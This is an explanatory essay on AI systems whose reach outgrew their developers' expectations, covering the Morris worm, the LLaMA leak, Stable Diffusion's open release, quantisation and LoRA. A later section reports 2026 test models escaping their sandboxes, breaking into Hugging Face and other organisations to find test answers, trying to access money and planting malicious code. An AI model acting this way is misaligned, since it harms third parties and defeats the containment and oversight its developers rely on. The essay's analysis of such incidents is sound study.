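# Unexpectedly large effects of AI that is leaked, copied or adopted beyond its developers' intentions

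## What counts as an impact bigger than expected

OpenClaw, an AI program that carries out tasks on its user's behalf, began as a hobby project. By early 2026, it and its derivatives had become the fastest-growing open source projects in history, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI can harm whole societies, describes an impact as "bigger than expected" when an AI technology causes societal-scale harm although its creators did not expect it to have a major impact on society. Societal-scale harm means harm to a society or its institutions, such as the financial system, or harm to individuals so widespread that it amounts to the same. OpenClaw's growth plausibly meets the condition about expectation, since few people start a hobby project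 expecting mass use, but whether it also harmed a society cannot be determined from download figures.

### Models, weights and access

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, usually after learning from data how to do so. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which represent the strength of the connections inside its neural network. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model, which affects how far it can spread beyond its developers.

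An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that an open source model also comes with its other essential components, such as code, training data and documentation, on terms that leave people free to use, study, modify and share it. Experts still disagree about which components an open source model must include.

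Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. The developer can then count the requests, refuse some of them, replace the model or switch it off, none of which it can do with a copy on somebody else's computer.

People who hold a copy of a model can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model the vocabulary of tax law or remove its refusals. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove. Even when a developer keeps the weights private, others can copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

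An AI agent is a program in which a model takes actions as well as answering, such as creating files, operating websites or handing work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot affects the world mostly through readers, who decide what to do with its answers. An agent can act without anyone making that decision, so a developer estimating its impact has to consider what the agent will do as well as how people will use it.

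### The decision tree

Critch and Russell modeled their classification on fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure they want to avoid and branch on successive conditions until they have covered every possible case. Critch and Russell start from the assumption that an AI technology has caused harm at a societal scale. They then ask five yes-or-no questions in order, and the first "no" determines which type a case belongs to.

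1. Can one identify a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, as primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the harm belongs to Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Critch and Russell's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many different companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in a matter of minutes.
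2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected": they foresaw a large effect and thought it would be a good one, or at least a safe one.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference. The creators saw the damage coming as a side effect of profit or influence and went ahead, much as a factory owner might with pollution.
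5. Were the creators acting on behalf of a state? If not, the harm is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

A tree like this covers every risk, but Critch and Russell acknowledge that this is easy to achieve. Sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive. They branched on accountability because the answers bear on where to look for new risks and what kind of policy might help. In *TASRA*, a forum post announcing the paper under the same title, Critch (2023) hoped the paper would make the case for logically exhaustive arguments as a way to find risks. He thought people outside his own circle often undervalue such arguments.

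Of the three borders that matter here, the one with diffuse responsibility (Type 1) is the least clear. In one of Critch and Russell's Type 1 stories, scientists release a free algorithm for predicting facts about people. Employers start using it to screen out applicants likely to face arrest, the rejected applicants drift into unemployment and petty theft, the police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and the predictions come true. The story could also be described as a research prototype put to a use its makers never planned, which is one of the tree's own examples of Type 2. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their Type 1 stories already show how a technology's scope grows when people copy it many times or modify it. They add that an unexpectedly large impact can occur even when a single team is responsible. A workable test is whether the original team could have prevented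 the harm by foreseeing how far its creation would go. If so, Type 2 is the better description. If the harm needed many independent parties, each acting for its own reasons and none able to stop it alone, it is Type 1.

An impact that is worse than expected is easier to separate from one that is bigger than expected. Critch and Russell imagine a technology giant with over a billion users that adds a tool for drafting email replies. The tool explains its suggestions to users in private and gets more positive feedback when an explanation makes them nervous, so it learns to make a large part of the population anxious and secretive. The company anticipated the tool's reach but misjudged its effect on people, so Critch and Russell's remedy is to measure whether users benefit, separately from how much they use the product. A developer that misjudged the size of the impact would need a way to notice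 or limit growth.

A harm can begin as a surprise to the developer and become a case of wilful indifference once the developer knows about it and lets it continue. Critch and Russell note that even when employees detect a risk of a bigger-than-expected impact, a company that profits from its present course may find it very hard to change. Their questions for classifying harms don't specify a date, but the answers can depend on one, since a developer may have been honestly surprised in March and fully informed by June. It makes sense to classify the harm done before the developer was informed as Type 2 (bigger than expected) and any harm it lets continue after that as Type 4 (wilful indifference).

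### Whose expectation, and of what

An impact counts as bigger than expected if it exceeds what the developer expected of the particular prototype, dataset, model or test that caused it. General announcements about a company's products can't set the expectation, because large AI companies routinely say their products will change the world, and by that standard nothing they made could have a bigger impact than expected. In Critch and Russell's story of a hate speech leak, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to test a moderation tool, and the test data leaks and does harm. The company may well have had high hopes for the tool, but it had none for the data, so the harm counts as bigger than expected.

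In the same story, the company might have known that its dataset would be harmful in public but not expected the public to see it. Critch and Russell list a "lab leak" among their examples of Type 2, and people who work with dangerous material usually know what a leak would mean. The test is what the creators thought would happen, all things considered, so a bad outcome they had considered and dismissed as unlikely can still qualify. This makes the class wider than the word "unexpected" suggests. If a team thought a leak had a one in twenty chance of happening and it happened, the case belongs in Type 2, and one can still blame the team for running the risk.

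Because the question about impact comes before the questions about harm and intent, the tree can put intentional harm in Type 2, along with honest accidents. Suppose someone writes a program to harass a few acquaintances, and strangers copy it until it torments half a country. The programmer meant harm but never expected a major impact on society, so the harm is Type 2. Critch and Russell do not discuss such a case. The classification is defensible for finding out why the scale was a surprise, but it is a poor guide to assigning guilt.

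It can also be unclear who the creators are. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, distinguishes between the developer of a general-purpose model, the developer who builds a specialised system for one application, and the deployer who puts a system into a product or service. A single chatbot may involve all three, each with a different forecast. The experts assigned primary responsibility for AI risks to general-purpose developers and to governance actors such as regulators, but for judging whether a particular harm was bigger than expected, the more useful forecast is that of whoever made the version that spread. If a fine-tuned variant spread widely and the original did not, that is the person who did the fine-tuning.

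The EU's AI Act uses a different test. As quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), it defines systemic risk by a model's reach or by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and security, regardless of what the developer expected. Failing to consider those effects doesn't exempt a company under the Act, whereas under Critch and Russell's scheme that failure is what puts it in Type 2. The Act's definition is also narrower because it covers only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A leaked dataset or a small, charming chatbot would fall outside it.

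Judging an impact by what developers expected tempts them to be dishonest, because claiming ignorance is the most comfortable response once a harm is public. It is safer to check what they wrote, planned or prepared for before release. Useful evidence includes the model card, which records a model's purpose and guidelines for its use, as well as internal forecasts, the size and make-up of the beta test, and any complaints from employees. Spending is better evidence than written claims. A company that rented servers for fifty million users expected about that many, whatever its spokesman says later, while its promise to transform civilisation may have been meant only to attract investors.

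These records are an incomplete guide to what developers expected. Open-weight models run on other people's machines, so the developer's own server orders show little about how many users it foresaw. Tight security around a dataset shows that its owners thought a leak would matter, but not that they expected one. A hobby project may leave no plans at all, which could equally mean that its developer expected a small impact or was careless.

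Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists the six types among many rival schemes and finds the coverage and categorisation in this literature fairly subjective. Chin prefers to describe each risk along seven dimensions. These include intent and reach, which is whether the consequences stay with those involved in an activity or spill over onto outsiders. The complaint about subjectivity is fair, as the border with Type 1 shows. But none of the seven dimensions covers how large an effect the creators expected, so an unintended harm that spills over onto outsiders might be either of Critch and Russell's two kinds of surprise. The six types are cruder, but they keep this distinction, which matters for understanding why developers misjudge scale.

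### Four routes to unexpected scale

A modest expectation can turn into a large effect in at least four ways, and in each the developer gets a different thing wrong.

In an accidental release, the developer wrongly assumed that weights, data or code would stay inside a group, or that a test would affect nothing outside the test environment. Any estimate of the effect on society would therefore have assumed that the release would reach almost nobody.

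Free copying follows a release that the developer intended, but the number of copies and how closely they resemble the original can differ from what was expected. Once people can download a model, nobody has a reliable count of the copies, and fine-tuning can produce versions whose behaviour the developer never tested. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that the risks spread internationally and irreversibly once the weights are out.

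Repurposing breaks the developer's assumption about how a system will be used. The system may have as many users as planned, but they use it for something else. General-purpose models are especially prone to repurposing. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system.

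An AI product can become far more popular than its developers expected without being leaked, modified or put to a new purpose, as ChatGPT did after its launch. Peer influence, the effect of other people's visible choices on whether someone adopts a system or acts on its advice, can speed up adoption and also change how the system affects its users. In Critch and Russell's fictional example, an advice bot does well in trials with separate individuals but causes trouble once whole groups of friends hear the same advice. A developer can therefore predict the number of users roughly correctly and still misjudge the size of the effect.

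Critch and Russell's examples include a lab leak, an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype and a "surprisingly addictive open-source product". The last combines copying with popularity, as real cases often do. OpenClaw is one such case, since its derivatives are evidence of copying and its growth is evidence of popularity.

All six types in the tree are types of harm because harm is the condition at its root, but the same routes can also lead to good effects. If "effect" replaces "harm" at the root, the question about the creators' expectations applies equally well to a modest research tool that turns out to be useful to thousands of laboratories. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a proposal for releasing models in tiers, open-weight models enable breakthrough research and broaden access to powerful tools, but they are impossible to contain once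 released and can be repurposed by people who want to get around their safeguards. A stranger can adapt an open model to a neglected language or use it for fraud, and the developer may have foreseen neither. A list of the harms that arrived by one route is therefore weak grounds for closing it, unless somebody has also looked for the benefits that came the same way.

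## Accidental release: leaked models, data and tests that reach the outside world

In the Hate Speech Leak, a story by Critch and Russell, researchers train a text generator to write large volumes of hate speech, which a social media company uses as test data. The generated arguments turn out to be quite creative, which helps the company build a robust hate speech detector. Then somebody accidentally leaks the collection onto the internet, and people looking to incite hatred reuse its contents as "scientifically proven insults".

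Training a detector on insults it already catches does little to improve it, so the researchers had every reason to prefer varied and persuasive ones. Those same qualities made the collection more harmful once it was public. The insults also had more credibility coming from a laboratory than they would have had if a stranger had posted them on a forum. Neither problem arises while the data stays inside the company, so a developer who considers only whether the project is safe as planned can be right about that and still badly misjudge its effect.

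The company could partly remedy the leak by giving other platforms its detector, which is good at recognising exactly the material that leaked, though Critch and Russell don't take their story that far. But Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that people can use knowledge of how a detection system works to evade it.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a real project with similar material, a fake-news generator called Grover. Researchers at the University of Washington built it because they believed that imitating a malicious user would help defenders prepare. They published code for building the model, gave the larger version's weights to researchers who asked by email, and made those weights public several months later. The Grover team could decide what to publish, to whom and when. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers can use such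 choices to make a release favour defenders, but researchers lose those choices when the material leaks.

### The Morris worm

The best-known precedent is the Morris worm, a program that did not involve AI but copied itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the internet consisted of just over 60,000 computers, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991). *The Morris Worm*, a retrospective from fifteen years later, points out that security had not been a major consideration for the designers of the internet or of Unix, the operating system that many of the machines ran.

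Morris released the worm on purpose, so this wasn't a leak, but he didn't intend it to multiply as fast as it did. Multiple copies on the same computer would use up its capacity and reveal the intrusion, so he had each arriving copy check whether the computer already had the worm, and not install itself if the answer was yes. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which draws on court documents, Morris undid this precaution because he worried that administrators would protect their machines by programming them to answer yes falsely. He had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes.

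The one-in-seven exception slows the copying but doesn't cap it. Suppose the worm has already reached every vulnerable machine, and each running copy contacts another machine once an hour. Without the exception, every machine would answer that it was already infected, and the total would stay at one copy per machine. With the exception, each copy produces on average a seventh of a new copy per hour, and the new copies make contacts of their own, so N copies grow to N × e^(t/7) after t hours. The number doubles about every five hours and rises thirtyfold in a day. At ten contacts an hour, it doubles every half hour.

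The worm did damage because its copies used up each machine's capacity and slowed one another down. The federal appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 found that he had underestimated how many times the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. He had also expected ordinary shutdowns, which happened every week or two, to clear away surplus copies, but these were too infrequent to help because the number of copies doubled in hours.

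Nobody knows exactly how many machines the worm reached. The usual figure is 6,000. According to Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, it came from someone's guess that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected ten percent of them. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped fight the worm, surveyed the network and found that it had infected about 2,000 computers within fifteen hours.

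According to Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, the internet had no commercial traffic yet, so the harm fell on researchers at government agencies and universities and on a handful of companies. Administrators who disconnected their machines lost their main way of communicating, which delayed the recovery. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

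Morris's check was a crude form of what Critch and Russell call scope sensitivity, which means that a system behaves more cautiously the more copies of it are running. Morris saw the danger of too many copies and wrote a rule against it, but he chose an exception without working out how often it would apply.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (essentially, weights). The announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), presented the models as a way to help researchers who lacked the computing power to study large ones. Meta offered the weights under a noncommercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and would decide case by case which applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could have them.

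A week later, on 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. People who download a torrent share pieces of the file with one another, so there is no central server for the owner to get shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

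An independent AI researcher who goes by the name shawwn described in an interview on 6 March how he copied the model. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. He told everyone about it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. It took him 90 minutes to put a complete copy on a hosting service that charged nothing for downloads. Distributing a model that size could once have cost thousands of dollars in fees, he said. More than 140,000 people saw his announcement, and his guess that thousands then downloaded the model is reasonable.

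On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta also sent a copyright takedown notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site, naming shawwn's repository (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to that repository and all the copies people had made of it there, 403 repositories in all. The takedown didn't affect the torrent, which didn't depend on GitHub, or the copies people already had. Meta said it would not give up its open research practices (Fortune, 2023).

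Approving applicants one at a time is a weak safeguard, because a single leak is enough to defeat it. If 1,000 people receive the weights and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing them on, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Each download link seems to have been personal, and shawwn thought Meta could probably trace the leaker from its list. Tracing the leaker might deter others, but it would not recover the leaked file.

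People began building on LLaMA almost at once. On 6 March Shawwn, an enthusiast, predicted that everyone would have something like ChatGPT on a home computer within two years at most, once somebody worked out how to train LLaMA to follow instructions. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which let people run the smaller versions on a laptop. On 13 March, much sooner than Shawwn had expected, Stanford researchers released a version that followed instructions, called Alpaca. They had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 by their own account. In their preliminary tests, Alpaca followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model did, though it was well short of ChatGPT.

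In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop them passing the model on, and whether it had considered alternatives such as offering access through an API. They called the leak regrettable but predictable, and wrote that Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They also acknowledged that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating the field.

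The senators' evidence of harm from LLaMA itself was weak. They cited people who had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. They also cited Alpaca, which Stanford took offline after it gave false and troubling answers, although the headline in their footnote also mentions rising costs. The worst abuses in the letter, such as pornographic deepfakes and malware, involved Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT.

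The senators also reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from a supposed son asking for money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it. The comparison was uneven, because LLaMA was a raw model that continued whatever text it received, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests. Still, OpenAI could keep improving ChatGPT's refusals, whereas Meta could not add any to the leaked copies of LLaMA.

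Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science.

### What the leak itself changed

Large language models were already available for anyone to download in March 2023. BLOOM, built by an international group of researchers, had 176 billion parameters and had been public since July 2022. Meta had also released versions of an earlier model, OPT, with up to 66 billion parameters. Shawwn was therefore wrong when he told his interviewer that the largest public model so far had 20 billion parameters.

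More importantly, he was right that LLaMA was unusually good for its size. The leak therefore gave people without a server room a useful model. By Meta's own measurements, the 13-billion-parameter version did better on most standard tests than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Shawwn noted that the largest LLaMA ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent, while a model of that class usually needed eight.

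Shevlane and Dafoe's concept of "counterfactual possession" helps to assess how much difference the leak made. It refers to knowledge that a would-be attacker would have obtained even without publication, for example by producing it independently or by waiting for somebody else to publish something similar. Hardly anyone could have produced LLaMA independently, since Meta trained the largest version on about 2,000 A100s for three weeks, which at shawwn's price comes to roughly $2 million. But the wait for a similar model would have been short. VentureBeat described a wave of new open source models by June, and on 18 July Meta released Llama 2, whose weights almost anyone could download and use commercially.

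If all of that would have happened anyway, the leak brought wide access forward by four or five months. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that developers should not use this reasoning to justify a release in advance, because every team could excuse its own release by pointing to the next team's. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sound advice for deciding whether to publish, but the right measure of a past leak's effect is how much sooner it brought wide access.

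It is less clear whether Meta would have released Llama 2 openly without the leak, but it was already leaning that way. It had released OPT the year before, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. The leak may have hastened the decision by showing Meta how much unpaid work outsiders would do on its model. Alpaca is weaker evidence of the leak's effect, because its makers were the sort of academics Meta had invited to apply and would probably have built it anyway. The leak did allow people who had never applied to repeat the recipe.

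Shevlane and Dafoe expect the people who gain most from a publication to be in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to produce it themselves. LLaMA's first weeks fit this expectation quite well. Many early users concluded that the model was bad because Meta's default settings made it repeat itself endlessly, and it took a skilled user like shawwn to find better ones. In March 2023 the model would have been very useful to a skilled hobbyist but of little use to a casual fraudster. The public record shows that the leak had a far larger effect than a programme for approved researchers implied, but the effect was mostly a burst of new software, and the documented harm was well below a societal scale.

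A January 2024 leak from Mistral, a French AI company, changed much less. An anonymous user posted one of its models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, under the name miqu-1-70b. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had trained on top of Llama 2, which Meta had openly released. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which can help an owner recognise a leaked file but doesn't stop it spreading. Mensch didn't demand its removal and suggested on the model's page that the poster might consider attribution. Mistral had little to lose because it had already published other models openly and had better ones on the way.

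### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Their commands took effect on other people's machines, though OpenAI had meant them to affect only a test environment. Unlike LLaMA, the models themselves did not spread from one stranger's computer to another.

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that was not yet public. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails and confined them to a sandbox, a sealed environment that should have had no internet connection. On one test, the models looked for existing solutions instead of working one out. Without being instructed to, they got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts the answers to that test. The intrusion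 involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Hugging Face noticed that it had been hacked before OpenAI noticed that its models were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent, but it didn't know whose. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that Hugging Face learned whose it was only the following week. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own. According to the Center for AI Safety, they had been loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised.

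Over the next month, the chief technology officer of Modal Labs, another technology company, confirmed that OpenAI's models had also hacked the assets of a Modal customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, to assess their behaviour. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, which showed that it had missed and failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

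OpenAI plainly did not expect a test to affect another company, so the effect was bigger than expected in the ordinary sense, although harm to a few companies isn't societal-scale. How to classify the breach also depends on whether anyone at OpenAI understood the warning signs. If nobody did, the company's surprise was genuine and its monitoring was poor. If some employees did and the tests went on anyway, the case is closer to what Critch and Russell call wilful indifference. The phrase "missed and failed to act on" could describe either case.

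OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, another leading AI developer, to look for similar cases, and it found some. The Center for AI Safety reports that several of Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations, as early as April. One model tried to access money without permission and placed malicious code in a repository from which people download software. Anthropic discovered the incidents about three months after the first one, and might not have looked for them if Hugging Face had not raised the alarm about another developer's model.

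How worrying this is depends partly on how closely a test resembles ordinary use. Fortune (2026) stressed that OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced limits that companies normally build into the models they sell, and had assigned these models a hacking task rather than letting them choose their own goal. That is a good reason not to expect the public version of the same model to attack a stranger's server during ordinary work. But testing itself remains risky, because a developer can't learn the most a model can do with the limits switched on. The danger arose in the same way in the Hate Speech Leak, where the company needed its test material to be as potent as possible and relied on none of it getting out. Critch and Russell (2023) compare failures to contain very powerful systems to Chernobyl, and the comparison fits especially well here because the reactor exploded during a safety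 test for which the operators had disabled some of its protections.

The Center for AI Safety expects models to keep escaping because their abilities are improving much faster than computer security. It also sees the breach as evidence of misalignment, meaning that the models worked towards something other than what people wanted from them. The claim of misalignment has good support in this case, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill and the models went after the answers. The forecast of more escapes assumes that the sandboxes failed because the models were too good for them, but the missed warnings suggest that part of the problem was that nobody was paying enough attention. A developer can fix inattention much sooner than it can rebuild computer security.

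The damage appears to have been limited, but one commentator told KQED that this was the first very big example of a highly capable model harming a third party by doing something its creator hadn't intended. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models. They cited the breach as an example of why the bill was needed, though its draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's first public statement. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reporting duty applies only to a short list of serious events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when they occur outside "structured testing". A company in OpenAI's position could argue that it had nothing to report.

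### What could be taken back

| Case | What got out | Could anyone recall it? | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | A program that copied itself | Yes, by cleaning one machine at a time | Thousands of computers out of use, some for days |
| LLaMA, 2023 | The weights of four models | No, though Meta closed a link and GitHub removed 403 repositories | Isolated misuse |
| Mistral, 2024 | A compressed copy of an old model | No, and Mistral didn't try | None that Mistral disclosed |
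| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | The actions of two models | OpenAI could stop the models but not undo the intrusions | Break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | The actions of several models | Anthropic could stop the models but not undo the intrusions | Break-ins at three organisations, malicious code in a software repository |

Irreversible leaks have caused the least documented harm, and the clearest victims are in cases where the developer could have switched the model off. A company can stop a model on its own servers within minutes, but only once it knows that something is wrong. OpenAI took days to find out and Anthropic took months. Both companies could have shut their models down all along, so for runaway activity, the speed of detection matters more than the power to shut a model down.

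The difference in documented harm may also be partly due to how easily each kind of harm can be traced. A company that suffers a break-in has records of it and good reason to investigate. Someone who receives a fraudulent message can't tell whether the sender wrote it with a leaked copy of LLaMA, with ChatGPT or by hand, and Meta can't see what people do with the copies. The harm from leaked weights could therefore be considerably larger than what has been documented.

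## Open release: how copying and modification take a model beyond its developer's reach

On 22 August 2022 Stability AI, a London company, let anyone download the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. The company expected mass use, having predicted in its launch announcement earlier that month that the model would help billions of people make art within seconds. It was much less able to predict which versions people would use, because anyone could change the model and give away the modified versions.

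The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, permitted copying and modification, even for profit. It prohibited certain uses, including harassment, exploiting minors and spreading falsehoods to harm others, and required anyone who distributed a modified version to bind its users to the same prohibitions. It also reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though Stability had no technical way to reach a file on somebody else's computer.

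### Copies and mirrors

Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, put the cost of training the model at about $600,000. The finished file was about 4 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in under six minutes. Each copy works as well as the original, and anyone who has one can offer it from another site, known as a mirror. Stability could have withdrawn the model only if every holder had deleted it, because anyone with a remaining copy could distribute it again. An open release is therefore irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later.

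Runway, a company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 in October 2022 and deleted its Hugging Face page in August 2024. By then many other people had copies of the file. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Among models uploaded in the last year of that period, a copy of version 1.5 ranked second, with 2.4% of downloads, just behind R1, a much newer model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Another copy, labelled as an archive, ranked fifth.

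A developer can also try to retire a model by offering something better. It often helps that interest in open models fades quickly. Hugging Face (2026) puts the average period of active interest at about six weeks. But this approach worked poorly for Stability. Version 2.0, released in November 2022, was trained on images filtered to exclude most nudity, and many users complained and stayed with 1.5.

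### Compression for ordinary computers

Stable Diffusion could run on a good home graphics card from the start, but most language models are too large. A model with 7 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), needs 14 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone, which is more than many home graphics cards have.

Quantisation reduces this by storing each weight less precisely. Four bits per weight allow only sixteen values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a scale for each block. If the weights in a block lie between −0.8 and 0.7, sixteen levels spaced 0.1 apart cover them, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. The 14 gigabytes shrink to about 3.5, plus a little for the scales. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, but usually by little enough that people accept it so that they can run the model at all.

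In a sample of the most popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined by hand, quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Most quantisation happens outside the companies that train the models. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, into GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models. Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of them.

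A developer who expects only well-equipped laboratories to run a model may be wrong within weeks, because an outsider can shrink it. Compression has limits, though. Models downloaded in 2025 averaged about 20 billion weights, but the median was only 406 million, up from 326 million in 2023. Longpre and colleagues infer that a minority of users with powerful equipment moved to very large models, while the typical user's hardware improved much more slowly.

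### Fine-tuning with 0.4% of the numbers

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. The training software stores several extra numbers for each weight, such as a running average of recent changes, and a common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight in total. A 7-billion-weight model therefore needs around 112 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for a hobbyist with one graphics card.

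In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns:

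new W = W + B × A

B and A each contain 32,768 numbers, so the software trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. Their product is still a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, so the correction can alter every weight in W. It can't alter them all independently, because it has to combine just eight patterns. The number of patterns is called the rank, and doubling it doubles how many numbers the software trains. A low rank is often enough because teaching a finished model a new tone or task takes a much simpler change than teaching it a language did.

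The saving is even larger for a whole model. The smallest LLaMA model has 32 layers with matrices of this size. Correcting two matrices in each layer means training 64 × 65,536 numbers, or about 4.2 million, which is 0.06% of the model. At two bytes each, these numbers fill a file of about 8 megabytes, called an adapter, while the model takes up about 13 gigabytes. Anyone who already has the original model can download the adapter in seconds and add it. The computer doing the training still has to hold the original weights in memory, but they can be compressed.

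Some changes to Stable Diffusion are even smaller. A technique called textual inversion gives the model one new "word", a list of 768 numbers, that stands for an object or a drawing style shown in a few example pictures. The sd-concepts-library, a community collection of these words, received 2.8% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted after filtering out ones that looked automatic, compared with 2.3% for DeepSeek's models.

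People can also merge models without any training. The simplest way is to average each weight across two fine-tuned versions of the same original model. The merged model may combine the abilities of both or do neither job well. Although merging is easy, merged models made up only 3.8% of downloads in the hand-examined sample in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025.

### How far the versions spread

Before Stable Diffusion's release, models of its type accounted for less than 1% of Hugging Face downloads, and within about a year they reached 20%. Online communities and unaffiliated individuals produced thousands of adapters and styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the twenty largest grew from about 20% to more than half. Longpre and colleagues attribute much of this shift to Stable Diffusion and the cheap customisation that followed it. The timing is consistent with that explanation,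 though OpenAI's speech and image models were also gaining users at the time. Many illustrators and hobbyists could now adapt a model to their own work without asking a company, but some people used the same freedom to make sexual images of real women.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another, using the parent that each uploader had declared. One example is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them quantised copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, but through them the family grew to 147 models over five generations. If IBM fixed a flaw in the original, the other 146 models would stay as they were until the people who made them repeated their work.

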